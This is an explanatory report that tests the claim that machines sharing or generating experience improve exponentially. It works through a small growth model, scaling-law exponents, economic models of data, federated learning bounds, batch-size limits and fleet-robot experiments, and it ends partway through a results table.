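# Whether machines that share experience, or generate it for one another, can improve exponentially

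## The claim, and what exponential improvement would require

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, without a programmer writing out the rules. People usually supply the data, such as captioned photographs or recordings of speech, but another machine can also supply it. For example, a robot can send other robots a record of what happened when it tried to open a door, and a program can make up problems for another program to solve.

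In January 2018, an article on machines that teach one another quoted the roboticist Hod Lipson, who said that when machines share their experiences, or create synthetic ones for each other, their improvement is "self-amplifying, and therefore exponential". The article's examples were Tesla's cars, turbines with digital twins, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

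The Tesla example dates from October 2015, when the company launched Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, at the launch: "When one car learns something, they all learn it." He also called each driver an "expert trainer" for the system. Every recent car had a camera, a radar, 12 other sensors and a permanent wireless connection, and sent records of its driving to Tesla's servers. Tesla trained its algorithms on these records, tested the result and included it in a later software release. It also used the records to draw maps with 100 times the detail of ordinary navigation systems. On this account, Tesla learned from all the cars' records and sent every car the same update, rather than each car learning on the road.

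Within weeks, according to the website Electrek, owners were describing on a forum how Autopilot was getting better. Stanford CIS's *Musk Says Tesla's New Autopilot Could Have Saved Driver* reports at least 90,000 Autopilot cars driving roughly 1.5 million miles a day. Neither fact is much evidence of exponential improvement, because the forum posts don't measure how fast Autopilot improved and the mileage measures only how much driving the system had to learn from.

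A digital twin is a software copy of a particular machine that engineers keep up to date with the machine's sensor readings. The twin of a turbine can simulate storms and faults that the real turbine has never experienced. Lipson's claim covers both shared and generated experience. Tesla's cars share experience they have gathered in the world, AlphaGo Zero generates its own, and a digital twin does some of both. Sharing and generating need separate treatment because they affect the speed of learning in different ways.

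### What passes between the machines

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It might, for example, take in a camera image and output a steering angle. Training means changing the weights step by step so that the output comes closer to what the trainer wants. A model that takes in a situation and outputs an action, as in driving or a game, is usually called a policy. A policy often learns from a reward, a number that scores how well an attempt went. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Experience here means records of attempts at a task and their outcomes, used for learning.

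Machines can share changes to their weights, records of their attempts, or data they have generated. A weight update is a list of small corrections, one for each weight, that a machine works out from its own data. Another machine can use the update immediately, but only if it has the same arrangement of weights. Records of attempts are more widely useful because machines with different designs can also train on them. Google's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* (2016) points out that robots can instantly send each other such records over a network, which it calls "cloud robotics". Generated data, also called synthetic data, comes from a model or a simulation rather than from people or the physical world.

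Pooling means combining what several learners have gathered or learned so that all of them benefit. It is older than Tesla's fleet, and how engineers arrange it matters. In Bongard (2009), four-legged robots built models of their own bodies, which they could use to diagnose damage. They built these models faster when they shared them, and they did better when each robot ran its own modeling process and swapped results than when all of them relied on one common process.

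A shared record of a real skid contains a fact about ice, but a synthetic skid generated by a model contains only information already in the model, unless an outside signal corrects it. An outside signal is information about the task that does not come from the model in training, such as the rules of a game, a physical outcome or a human label. A training loop with no outside signal is called a closed loop.

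### A model of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period of time, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. A curve can rise and keep getting steeper without being exponential. The small mathematical model below helps show when machines that learn from each other would improve exponentially. The model is original to this report, though its ingredients are standard.

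Let C be the ability of the machines, measured for example as 1 divided by their error rate. Let D be the useful data they have accumulated. The first assumption is that ability grows as a power of data:

C = D^a

The number a is the learning exponent. If a were 1, twice the data would halve the errors. The second assumption concerns the supply of data. N machines add to the common stock at the rate

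dD/dt = k·N·C^g

Here k is a constant that sets how much data one machine gathers per unit of time, and the feedback exponent g measures how strongly greater ability raises the supply of useful data. If g is 0, ability has no effect on how fast machines gather data. If g is 1, machines that are twice as able gather it twice as fast.

The word "useful" matters because a large amount of experience may add little to D. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robots learned tasks from human demonstrations. Their success with new objects and in new places rose roughly as a power of the number of objects and places in training. With the objects and places held constant, there was no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. Likewise, thousands of cars on the same commuter road may add many miles to the total but little to D.

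Putting the first equation into the second gives an equation in D alone:

dD/dt = k·N·D^(a·g)

Everything now depends on the product a·g.

- If a·g is below 1, data grows in the long run as t^(1/(1−a·g)), and ability as t^(a/(1−a·g)). This is growth as a power of time. The percentage gain per year shrinks, and each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If a·g equals 1, the rate at which data arrives is proportional to the data already there. Data grows as e^(kNt) and ability as e^(akNt), which is exponential growth.
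- If a·g is above 1, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting from a stock D₀, the date is D₀^(1−a·g) / ((a·g−1)·k·N).

If a is 0.3, doubling ability takes about ten times the data, since 2^(1/0.3) is about 10. If ability has no effect on the supply of data, machines that reach a certain level after one year reach twice that level after ten years and four times after a hundred. If g is 1, the supply rises in proportion to ability. Ability then grows as about t^0.43, and the machines reach two, four and eight times their first-year level after roughly 5, 25 and 128 years. The feedback helps a good deal, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. For exponential growth, g must be 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Each doubling of ability must raise the flow of useful data tenfold, because the next doubling needs ten times as much.

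| Feedback exponent g | a·g, with a = 0.3 | Ability in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | t^0.3 |
| 1 | 0.3 | t^0.43 |
| 2 | 0.6 | t^0.75 |
| 3 | 0.9 | t^3 |
| 3.33 | 1 | exponential |
| 4 | 1.2 | infinite at a finite date |

So "self-amplifying" does not entail "exponential". Any g above 0 makes the process self-amplifying in the ordinary sense, since better machines get more to learn from. Compounding is a stronger condition: each gain makes the next one come faster. The dividing line shows up when the model has ability as its only variable:

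dC/dt = a·k·N·C^r, where r = 1 + g − 1/a

This has the same form as dA/dt = kA^r, an equation that Ord (2026) takes from economics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Growth is linear when r is 0, exponential when r is 1, and reaches infinity in finite time when r is greater than 1. With a at 0.3 and g at 1, r is about −1.3, so each gain slows the next. Gains begin to compound once g passes 2.3. Between 2.3 and 3.3, the curve bends upward but is not exponential, though it could easily be mistaken for an exponential over a few years of data.

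### How large the exponents are

The value 0.3 comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots, and the exponent is lower for most other tasks. Researchers describe the effect of data with a scaling law, in which loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, falls toward a floor as a power of model size, data or computing (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) reports data exponents of 0.28 from the original study of the Chinchilla language models and 0.37 from a replication, and its own theory predicts one third.

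Image recognition gives lower figures. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) fitted error rates from studies at Google and Facebook and found exponents between 0.033 and 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. The Google data included up to 300 million images. They also cite a range of 0.07 to 0.35 for speech, translation and image tasks. Exponential growth would need a g of about 12 at an exponent of 0.082, and 2.9 even at 0.35.

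Whether better methods could raise a is an open question. Liu and Gore hypothesize that generic features of today's networks fix the exponents, and that the details of data and design alter only the coefficients, though they say this needs more testing. In the growth model, a better coefficient has the same effect as a larger k, which makes everything happen sooner but doesn't change the regime. By contrast, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent from how quickly the next word becomes more predictable as the context grows, and how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance. If that is right, machines that generate data with different statistics could in principle change a.

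Estimates of g are much harder to find. In a fleet of cars, a better Autopilot attracts buyers and leads drivers to use it more, which adds miles. But it also makes fewer mistakes, and if the company learns most from mistakes, each mile becomes less useful as the system improves. The feedback exponent could then be negative.

Later work on driving has measured the effect of data without testing the feedback. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at the self-driving company Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving. The loss fell as a power law in the amount of computing used for training, and results in simulated driving improved along with it. The data included only miles driven entirely by human safety drivers, so the supply of data did not depend on how well the models drove, and g was zero by design. Smooth improvement of this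 kind is good evidence for the first equation, but it does not test the second.

### More machines, and a growing number of them

Sharing experience enters the model through N, the number of machines, which appears only in the product k·N that multiplies time. A hundred machines after one year are therefore as able as one machine after a hundred years. This speed-up is linear, since N machines together need about 1/N of the time that one needs. In practice it is an upper limit, because machines that do similar things gather overlapping data. With a at 0.3 and g at 1, a hundred machines are about seven times as able as one machine at the same date. This is a large but one-time gain, because a fixed N only multiplies time by a constant, which cannot turn growth as a power of time into exponential growth.

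Ability can grow exponentially if the fleet itself does. Suppose N grows at a constant rate n and ability has no effect on the supply of data. The accumulated data then also grows at rate n, and ability grows exponentially at rate a·n. If the number of cars rises by 50 percent a year and a is 0.3, ability rises by about 13 percent a year, or 19 percent with g at 1. A plot of the software's quality would show an exponential curve, but the cause would be the growing number of cars. Once the fleet stops growing, ability grows only as a power of time. Any test of Lipson's claim on a fleet therefore has to correct for growth in the number of machines.

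Generating experience can also raise N, since copies of a simulated turbine need only computing time. Its effect on g is more interesting, because greater ability can directly make the data more valuable. A stronger Go player is a stronger opponent for its own copy, and a model that solves harder problems may be able to set harder ones. If g reaches 3 anywhere, it is more likely to do so when machines generate experience than when a fleet of cars shares it.

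The equations treat learning as continuous, but real systems, such as Tesla's, learn in rounds. The machines produce data, and then someone trains the next software version on it. Ord shows that rounds of a fixed length rule out a blow-up at a finite date, however much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. A blow-up would require rounds that shrink toward zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. With a·g above 1, growth in rounds of constant length is still faster than exponential. Exponential growth is also possible with such rounds, as a fixed percentage gain per round.

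### The choice of scale

Whether a curve is exponential depends partly on what the vertical axis measures. Some changes of measure don't affect the answer. If one researcher reports 1/error and another reports its square, the second finds a learning exponent twice as large and a feedback exponent half as large, so the product a·g stays the same. Switching to a logarithm or a percentage does affect whether the curve is exponential.

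Elo ratings, which rank players of chess and Go, are logarithmic. Each player has an underlying strength, and the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, with constants chosen to suit an older chess scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent, so steady gains in Elo don't prove that improvement is slow. Ord notes that papers on chess programs report linear progress in Elo when they could as fairly report exponential progress.

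Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. A system that improves from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent cuts its errors tenfold each time, but its accuracy rises by 9 points and then by only 0.9. The average time between failures has no upper limit, and Ord observes that it can rise to infinity when reliability reaches 100 percent, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

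The floor in a scaling law, which is the lowest possible error, causes a subtler problem. Liu and Gore attribute the floor for language models to the unpredictability of text, since even a perfect model cannot know which word a writer will choose. Suppose the floor on some task is 2 percent. If ability means 1/error, it can never pass 50, whatever the exponents. Defining ability as 1 divided by the error above the floor allows it to rise exponentially without limit. As total error fell from 3 to 2.1 to 2.01 percent, ability by this measure would grow tenfold at each step, but most users would not notice the second step.

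Saturation, where gains shrink toward zero as data, machines or rounds increase, can also come from the learner. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) has an example close to Tesla's. A model that imitates recorded drivers made fewer errors with more training scenes, then approached a plateau after about 20,000. The limit may be in the model rather than the task. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that when a model is too small for its data, further data mostly repeats patterns the model cannot fully represent.

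### Feedback in the economics of data

Economists have studied the same loop in firms. Customers generate data, the data improves the product, and the better product brings more customers. Jones and Tonetti's running example is self-driving cars, with Tesla, Uber and Waymo as the firms. In their model, output is proportional to labor times data raised to a power η (eta), and each unit of output yields one unit of data. Because η is less than 1, an initial gain leads to further gains that get smaller and smaller. The fully summed series gives 1/(1−η), which appears in the exponent of the production function. In their words, "the virtuous circle explodes" if η is 1 or more, because the series then has no finite sum.

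This is the condition on a·g again, with η as the learning exponent and a feedback exponent of 1. Their preferred value of η is 0.06, derived from a guess at data's share of the economy. It makes the multiplier about 1.06, so the loop adds very little. When firms can also use each other's data, each doubling in the number of firms raises output per person by about 4.5 percent through the data alone. Long-run growth in the model is proportional to population growth, and the part due to data has the factor η/(1−η). The growth model above gives the same expression for a growing fleet when g is 1. In both models, the exponential growth comes from growth in the population or the fleet, which is outside the loop.

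*A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) takes a stricter view of what data can do, treating it as a means of prediction. A firm tries to guess the best way to make its product, which changes over time, and data reduces the error in that guess. When data is scarce, a feedback loop can dominate, in which a firm with a little more data makes better goods, sells more and so collects data even faster. For some parameter values, the firm's stock of knowledge follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, while for others returns diminish from the start. A young firm on the steep part of the curve would look much like an example of Lipson's claim.

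The curve flattens because forecast error cannot fall below zero and some events cannot be forecast. Farboodi and Veldkamp prove that data can sustain growth in their model economy only if perfect forecasts would make output infinite and nothing relevant about tomorrow is fundamentally random. They consider both conditions implausible. *A Growth Model of the Data Economy*, an earlier version of the paper, also concluded that accumulating predictive data cannot by itself sustain long-run growth.

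Jones and Tonetti assume a power law without a ceiling, which fits the Google image data, where the error rate shows no sign of flattening. They suspect that their main results on sharing would also hold with bounded returns. The two papers differ less on exponential growth than their assumptions suggest, because at realistic exponents the data loop alone doesn't produce it in either paper.

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, unlike the growth model above, data becomes less useful as the world changes, and a firm that knows more loses a larger share of its knowledge in each period. Even if the loss is a constant fraction δ of the stock per unit of time, data stops growing when a·g is below 1, at the point where losses equal new arrivals, and ability levels off at (k·N/δ)^(a/(1−a·g)). With a at 0.3 and g at 1, doubling the size of a fleet then raises the plateau by about 35 percent. This limit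 applies to cars and shops, because roads and customers' tastes change, but not to Go, whose rules are fixed. The record of a Go game stays accurate, though a much stronger player may have little left to learn from it.

Farboodi and Veldkamp describe one exception, an extension of the model in which firms use data for research and development. A good forecast then adds a permanent improvement to the product, on top of all earlier ones, whereas in the original model it only brought the product closer to a fixed best version. Data can sustain growth in this case, and if each improvement multiplies quality instead of adding to it, the growth can be exponential. This holds only if the data that firms collect helps them discover new technology.

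## Copies of a network that pool what they learn

In the growth model, N machines learn exactly as one machine would if it gathered data N times as fast. Identical copies of a neural network come closer to this than most groups of machines. A neural network is built from many simple units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Two copies with the same weights respond to any input in the same way, so a weight change that helps one also helps the other.

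In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton contrasts digital computers, which can run exactly the same model on different hardware, with brain-like systems, whose knowledge depends on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware. A teacher cannot copy connection strengths into a pupil's head, so the pupil has to learn to imitate the teacher's output, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Thousands of digital copies of a model can each train on a different dataset and then average the changes to their connection strengths, so that every copy benefits from all the data. Hinton gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

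In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average what they have learned. The essay *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* puts human communication at 39 to 60 bits per second. At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 500 to 800 years to convey a trillion bits.

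Comparing bits overstates the difference. A copy computes its weight change from its data and from weights that all the copies already have, so the change cannot contain more information about the world than the data did. A book of 100,000 words holds a few million bits, and a trillion numbers derived from it hold no more. Engineers can also reduce how much data the copies exchange. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), copies of a language model exchanged 4-bit numbers, and only once every 30 or 100 training steps.

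The stronger argument for pooling is that it divides the work of learning. A copy that receives a weight change can use it at once, whereas a person who receives a book still has to read it. Only one copy has to learn from each piece of data for all of them to get the result. A thousand copies that divide a library among themselves could therefore learn from all of it in about a thousandth of the time one copy would need.

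None of this makes learning accelerate as the copies improve. In the growth model, running a thousand copies makes N large but leaves the feedback exponent g unchanged. Hinton concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and this could be true even if the advantage never grew.

### One round of averaging

Suppose a program predicts how many minutes a delivery will take. It has two weights, 2 minutes per kilometer of city street and 1 minute per kilometer of highway. Copies A and B both start with these weights, and one round goes as follows.

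1. Each copy compares a prediction with an outcome. A's delivery covered 2 km of city street and took 6 minutes, but A predicted 4. B's delivery covered 2 km of highway and took 1 minute, but B predicted 2.
2. Each copy computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. If the loss is half the squared error, each number is the error (prediction minus outcome) times the kilometers on that kind of road. A's gradient is (−4, 0) and B's is (0, 2).
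3. The copies exchange gradients and average them, which gives (−2, 1).
4. Both copies move their weights a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the city weight rises from 2 to 2.2 and the highway weight falls from 1 to 0.9.

The two copies are identical again. B now predicts city deliveries better than before, although it has no data about city streets.

Averaging also halved A's contribution, since A alone would have moved the city weight to 2.4. But the mean of many gradients is more reliable than any one of them, so the trainers can safely take longer steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a language model on mathematics problems and doubled the number of problems per update from 128 to 256. When they also raised the step size by a factor of √2, the model reached its target accuracy of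 about 77 percent in half as many updates, using the same total number of answers. With the step size unchanged, it needed 67 percent more answers.

In ordinary training, the copies average after every step, so their weights stay identical. Hinton describes copies that study separately and then pool their results, which is closer to DiLoCo, a method in which copies train on their own for many steps between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's results improve predictably with model size, as those of ordinary training do. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, going from two copies to four doubled the data per step and halved the number of steps. Robots usually pool records of their trials instead of averaging weights, and language models of different designs exchange text.

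### What theory guarantees

Mathematicians have proved that pooling gives simple learners a linear speed-up. Much of this work concerns Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating the long-run reward for each action in each situation, and corrects the estimates as it gathers experience. In federated Q-learning, several agents update their own tables and periodically replace them with the average of all the tables, without ever sharing their raw data.

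Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, studied agents that try to maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. They proved that N agents, each taking T samples of every action in every situation, can estimate the best achievable average reward with an error of at most about

constant / (N·T)^(1/3)

apart from logarithmic factors. Each agent therefore needs about 1/N of the samples that one agent would need alone. Halving the error takes eight times as many samples, so eight agents can halve it without any of them taking more samples than the single agent did. The number of averaging rounds depends on the accuracy required, but not on the number of agents.

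This result has the same form as the growth model. If ability is 1/error, the theorem guarantees a learning exponent of at least one third, and the number of agents appears only in the product N·T. The feedback exponent is zero, because a simulator supplies samples at the same rate however good the agents are. The guaranteed learning exponent is only one fifth for finding a good policy, which is harder than estimating the best average reward. The proofs assume that all agents face the same environment, that it has a limited number of situations, and that the simulator can produce any of them on demand.

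*Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Liang, Zhang and Xue, 2026) does not need the simulator and allows unlimited situations, as long as known features describe them linearly. It measures regret, which is how much less reward agents earn while learning than they would with the best policy. The bound on the total regret of N agents grows as √(N·T), where T is now the number of attempts per agent, so the bound for each agent falls as 1/√N. With a hundred agents, the bound for each is one tenth of the bound for an agent learning alone. The agents exchange summaries less often as learning goes on.

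Agents that communicate too rarely may gain nothing from one another. Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, studied agents that discount the future, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Such agents look ahead about 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps if γ is 0.99. If the number of averaging rounds is much smaller than this, ignoring logarithmic factors, then on some problems the guaranteed error does not improve however many agents take part.

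The cause is a bias that all the agents share. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but an agent's estimate of each is wrong by +1 or −1 at random. Q-learning values a situation by the highest estimate among its actions. That estimate is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so the agent's valuation is 0.5 on average. Averaging the valuations of a million agents still gives about 0.5, because averaging removes random errors but not a shared bias. If the agents instead average their estimates for each action before picking the best one, both estimates come out near 0 and the bias disappears. The agents therefore have to average often enough to keep the bias from building up.

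Salgia and Chi also designed an algorithm that gives a linear speed-up with close to the minimum communication. They tested it with 5 to 25 agents on a problem with three situations and two actions. The number of samples each agent needed fell in inverse proportion to the number of agents, and the communication per agent did not increase.

### Where extra copies stop helping

Adding copies stops speeding up learning once the averaged gradient is accurate enough. The gradient from a single example is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, the one that all possible data would give. Averaging N independent gradients reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so a hundred copies have a tenth of the noise and ten thousand have a hundredth. While the noise is much larger than the true gradient, the speed-up is still linear, because the progress possible in one step depends on the square of the noise,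 which falls as 1/N. Once the noise is small, reducing it further hardly changes the step. Extra copies can't shorten the sequence of steps, because the copies must take each step before they can compute the next.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + S/B)

Here B is the batch size, the total number of examples the copies average over in one step. S is the noise scale, roughly the variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared size of the true gradient. Suppose S is 1,000 and each copy handles 10 examples per step.

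| Copies | Examples per step | Speed-up over one copy | Share of a linear speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50.5 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 91.8 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1% |

No number of copies gives more than a 101-fold speed-up. The batch size around which returns start to diminish is called the critical batch size, though researchers define it differently. McCandlish and colleagues define it as the batch size at which training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

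The limit can be high. McCandlish and colleagues report useful batches of tens of thousands of images for ImageNet, a standard image collection, and of millions of time steps for the video game Dota 2. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Goyal and colleagues used 32 times as many processors (256 instead of 8) to train an image classifier to the same accuracy 29 times as fast (in 1 hour instead of 29).

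Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit directly for language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They started several training runs from the same saved model, each with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch that did as well as the smaller ones after 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens, in both models. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, so the 2018 formula predicts the shape of the curve better than the batch size at which it bends.

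*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) found that, for models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights, the critical batch size depended mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. When data and model size grew together, the critical batch size rose roughly as the square root of the data. Suppose a company always adds as many copies as it can use. The number of steps then also grows as the square root of the data, so the copies can learn from an amount of data that grows as the square of the time. With a learning exponent of 0.3, ability grows as t^0.6 instead of t^0.3. Doubling ability then takes about three times as long rather than ten, but ability still grows as a power of time. If the critical batch size levels off, as Merrill and colleagues found, growth eventually falls back to t^0.3.

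Li and colleagues found a similar limit for a language model that learns by trial and error. At batch sizes from 128 to 1,024 problems per update, the model needed about 123,000 answers to reach the target, while the number of updates fell from 120 to 15. At 2,048 and 4,096 problems, it needed 60 percent more answers, although the number of updates kept falling, to 6 at the largest size. The average size of the gradient, an indirect measure of noise, fell almost in proportion to the inverse square root of the batch size up to 1,024 problems, then began to level off. The team varied the batch size on fixed hardware, so the experiment shows how much work extra machines could usefully share, but it did not test adding machines.

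Copies also need different data. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a model with 1.5 billion weights that had to be trained repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens of text. Even when training time was limited, a smaller batch on fewer processors could give a lower error than a larger batch on more processors.

### A hundred and two tasks in parallel

Copies can also learn different tasks and share what they learn. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) describe a research program they call shared experience lifelong learning. Lifelong learning means learning tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones, which is hard for neural networks because new training tends to overwrite old weights. The program aims to develop agents that also reuse what others have learned, without a central authority.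 Soltoggio and colleagues propose measuring how much better n agents perform than one in a fixed time, and how much sooner they reach a fixed level of performance. They leave open what agents should share, when, and how one agent among millions would find what is relevant to it.

The SKILL experiment, reported in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023), was a large test of the idea. It used 102 image-classification tasks, such as naming flowers or types of room, with 5,033 classes and about 2 million training images in total. Every agent had the same network, already trained on ImageNet, and the network's weights stayed frozen. For each task, an agent trained only a small module that turned the network's output into class names. It then sent the module to all the other agents, along with a summary of what the task's images looked like. Each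 agent stored the modules it received and used the summaries to decide which module a new image needed. At the end, all the agents were identical and could do all 102 tasks.

According to USC Viterbi, the engineering school where most of the team worked, 102 agents with one task each cut the learning time by a factor of 101.5, after allowing for communication and combining the results. For 51 agents with two tasks each, the paper's table shows more than 99 percent of a perfect speed-up. The researchers calculated these speed-ups by counting arithmetic operations instead of timing the agents. They counted each byte sent as 1,000 operations and divided the learning work evenly among the agents, even though the datasets differ in size. If the largest task took three times as long as the average, the other agents would have to wait for it, and the speed-up with 102 agents would be at most 34.

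Sharing took little data, about 0.8 megabytes per task in the leanest version, but the total grows with the number of tasks. Laurent Itti, who led the work, hopes to scale it up to thousands or millions of tasks. Every agent has to receive a module for every task, and adding agents doesn't shorten the time this takes. If the overhead per task implied by the 101.5 figure stayed the same, the speed-up would level off near 20,000, even with a million agents and a million tasks.

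The agents also became worse at choosing the right module. They always chose correctly with one task, but only 85 to 87 percent of the time with 102. Ge and colleagues consider 500 tasks realistic without changes, though their trend lines reach zero between 800 and 1,000. Average accuracy over all the tasks was 67 to 72 percent, compared with 56 percent for the best of eight earlier methods. The most accurate version needed about 90 times as much computing as the one that needed the least. The number of agents made no difference to accuracy. A single agent that learned all 102 tasks in turn became just as accurate but took longer.

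N machines can finish a fixed list of tasks at most N times faster than one machine, because a single machine with enough memory and access to the same data could do all their work in turn, taking N times as long. If the list has 102 tasks, a 103rd agent also has nothing to do, and the gain ends when the list is finished.

For gains to compound, finished tasks would have to make new ones quicker to learn, and by a growing margin. Ge and colleagues tested whether agents could reuse one another's modules. When a new task combined classes that agents had already learned, training that started from the old weights reached its best accuracy after one or two passes through the data, compared with up to 30 from random weights. When the classes were only similar, such as vans and SUVs, reuse cut the passes from four to three. Reuse helped most when images were scarce. It raised accuracy on indoor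 scenes from 52 to 71 percent with three images per class, but only from 86 to 89 percent with all the images. An agent that learns the tasks in sequence can get the same benefits, but agents that learn them all at once cannot, because no modules are finished when they start.

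## Ninety-six robots that learn from each other's trials

Robots gather experience more slowly than the agents in the SKILL experiment, which learned from ready-made image collections. Each attempt takes time, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. In 2016, Google described robots that learned to open a door by pooling their attempts. Each robot acted on its own copy of a neural network, with some random variation, and sent a record of each attempt to a central server. The server used all the records to train a better network, which the robots copied regularly. In a second experiment, each robot had a different door, and an instructor guided its arm to show it how to open it. After a couple of hours of joint practice, the shared policy could open a door with a handle that none of the robots had seen. Google expected several robots to gather in weeks what would take one robot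 years, but its account includes no comparison of fleets of different sizes.

Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with up to 96 two-armed robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Their study is the best available test of Lipson's claim on physical machines.

### How the loop works

The policy takes in pictures from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "Pack the phone", and it outputs the next 30 arm movements, which take about one second. Before the loop began, the team trained the policy on human demonstrations and then on corrections, in which an operator took control of a robot that was about to fail. These two stages brought average success on five tasks to 81 percent. From then on, nobody showed the robots what to do, and the loop ran as follows.

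1. Every robot attempts the task with the current policy. A person marks the attempt as a success or a failure and resets the scene.
2. Successful attempts go into a store that the whole fleet shares. The policy never imitates failed attempts, but they serve as search queries.
3. For each failed attempt, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end. It finds the ten successful attempts with the most similar stretch, allowing for differences in speed, and adds about a second on either side.
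4. Training adjusts the policy to reproduce actions from the successful attempts, and uses the retrieved stretches more often than the rest.
5. After every 500 training steps, the robots receive the new policy and carry on.

If one robot keeps dropping the lid of a box, for example, the policy gets extra training on attempts in which other robots placed the lid properly. In a test with 16 robots on the phone-packaging task, the starting policy succeeded 79.2 percent of the time. Training with the search raised that to 86.7 percent. Training without it, which drew evenly on all the successful attempts, lowered the rate to 64.2 percent.

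The robots worked without waiting for one another. In the 96-robot run, which lasted from morning to early evening, the fleet completed 9,834 attempts, about 24 a minute. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3 percent of robot time because the unaffected robots kept working. Yu and colleagues estimate from the recorded timings that the fleet would have completed only a third as many attempts if every policy update had waited for one attempt from each robot. Without this independence, a fleet of N robots would gather far less than N times the experience of one.

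### Results by fleet size

The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packaging a phone. For each task, the team trained a separate policy with each fleet size, always from the same starting policy. Each robot collected experience for the same amount of time regardless of fleet size, so a fleet twice as large gathered roughly twice as much. Each finished policy made 120 attempts, 60 on each of two robots that were not used in training.

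With the largest fleet for each task, the loop raised the policies' average success rate from 81 to 97.3 percent. People operating the same hardware by remote control did worse than the improved policies on all five tasks, by an average of 16.7 percentage points.

The longest curve is for phone packaging, a task that takes two to three minutes. The robot puts a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone into a box and closes the lid.

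| Robots in training | Success | Failures in 120 attempts | Failures × robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% | 59 | 236 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 | 280 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 | 256 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 | 288 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 | 384 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 | 192 |

Yu and colleagues report the counts without fitting a curve to them, but failures fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of robots. This is why the last column changes so little while the fleet grows 24-fold. A straight line fitted to the six points on logarithmic axes has a slope of −0.99, close to the −1 that exact inverse proportion would give.

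The right-hand end of the curve is uncertain because the 96-robot policy failed only twice. The 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate runs from about 0.5 to 5.9 percent. If the 64-robot and 96-robot policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the observed six failures to two would occur more than a quarter of the time. This uncertainty alone means the slope between 4 and 96 robots could be anywhere from about −0.7 to −1.5. The results also cover only one finished policy per fleet size, so they don't show how much performance varies between training runs.

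The other four tasks have shorter curves. The next table gives failures in 120 attempts.

| Task | Starting policy | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 2 | – | 4 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Clothes folding | 17 | – | 20 | 7 | 2 | – |
| Phone charging | 48 | 72 | 12 | 6 | 3 | – |
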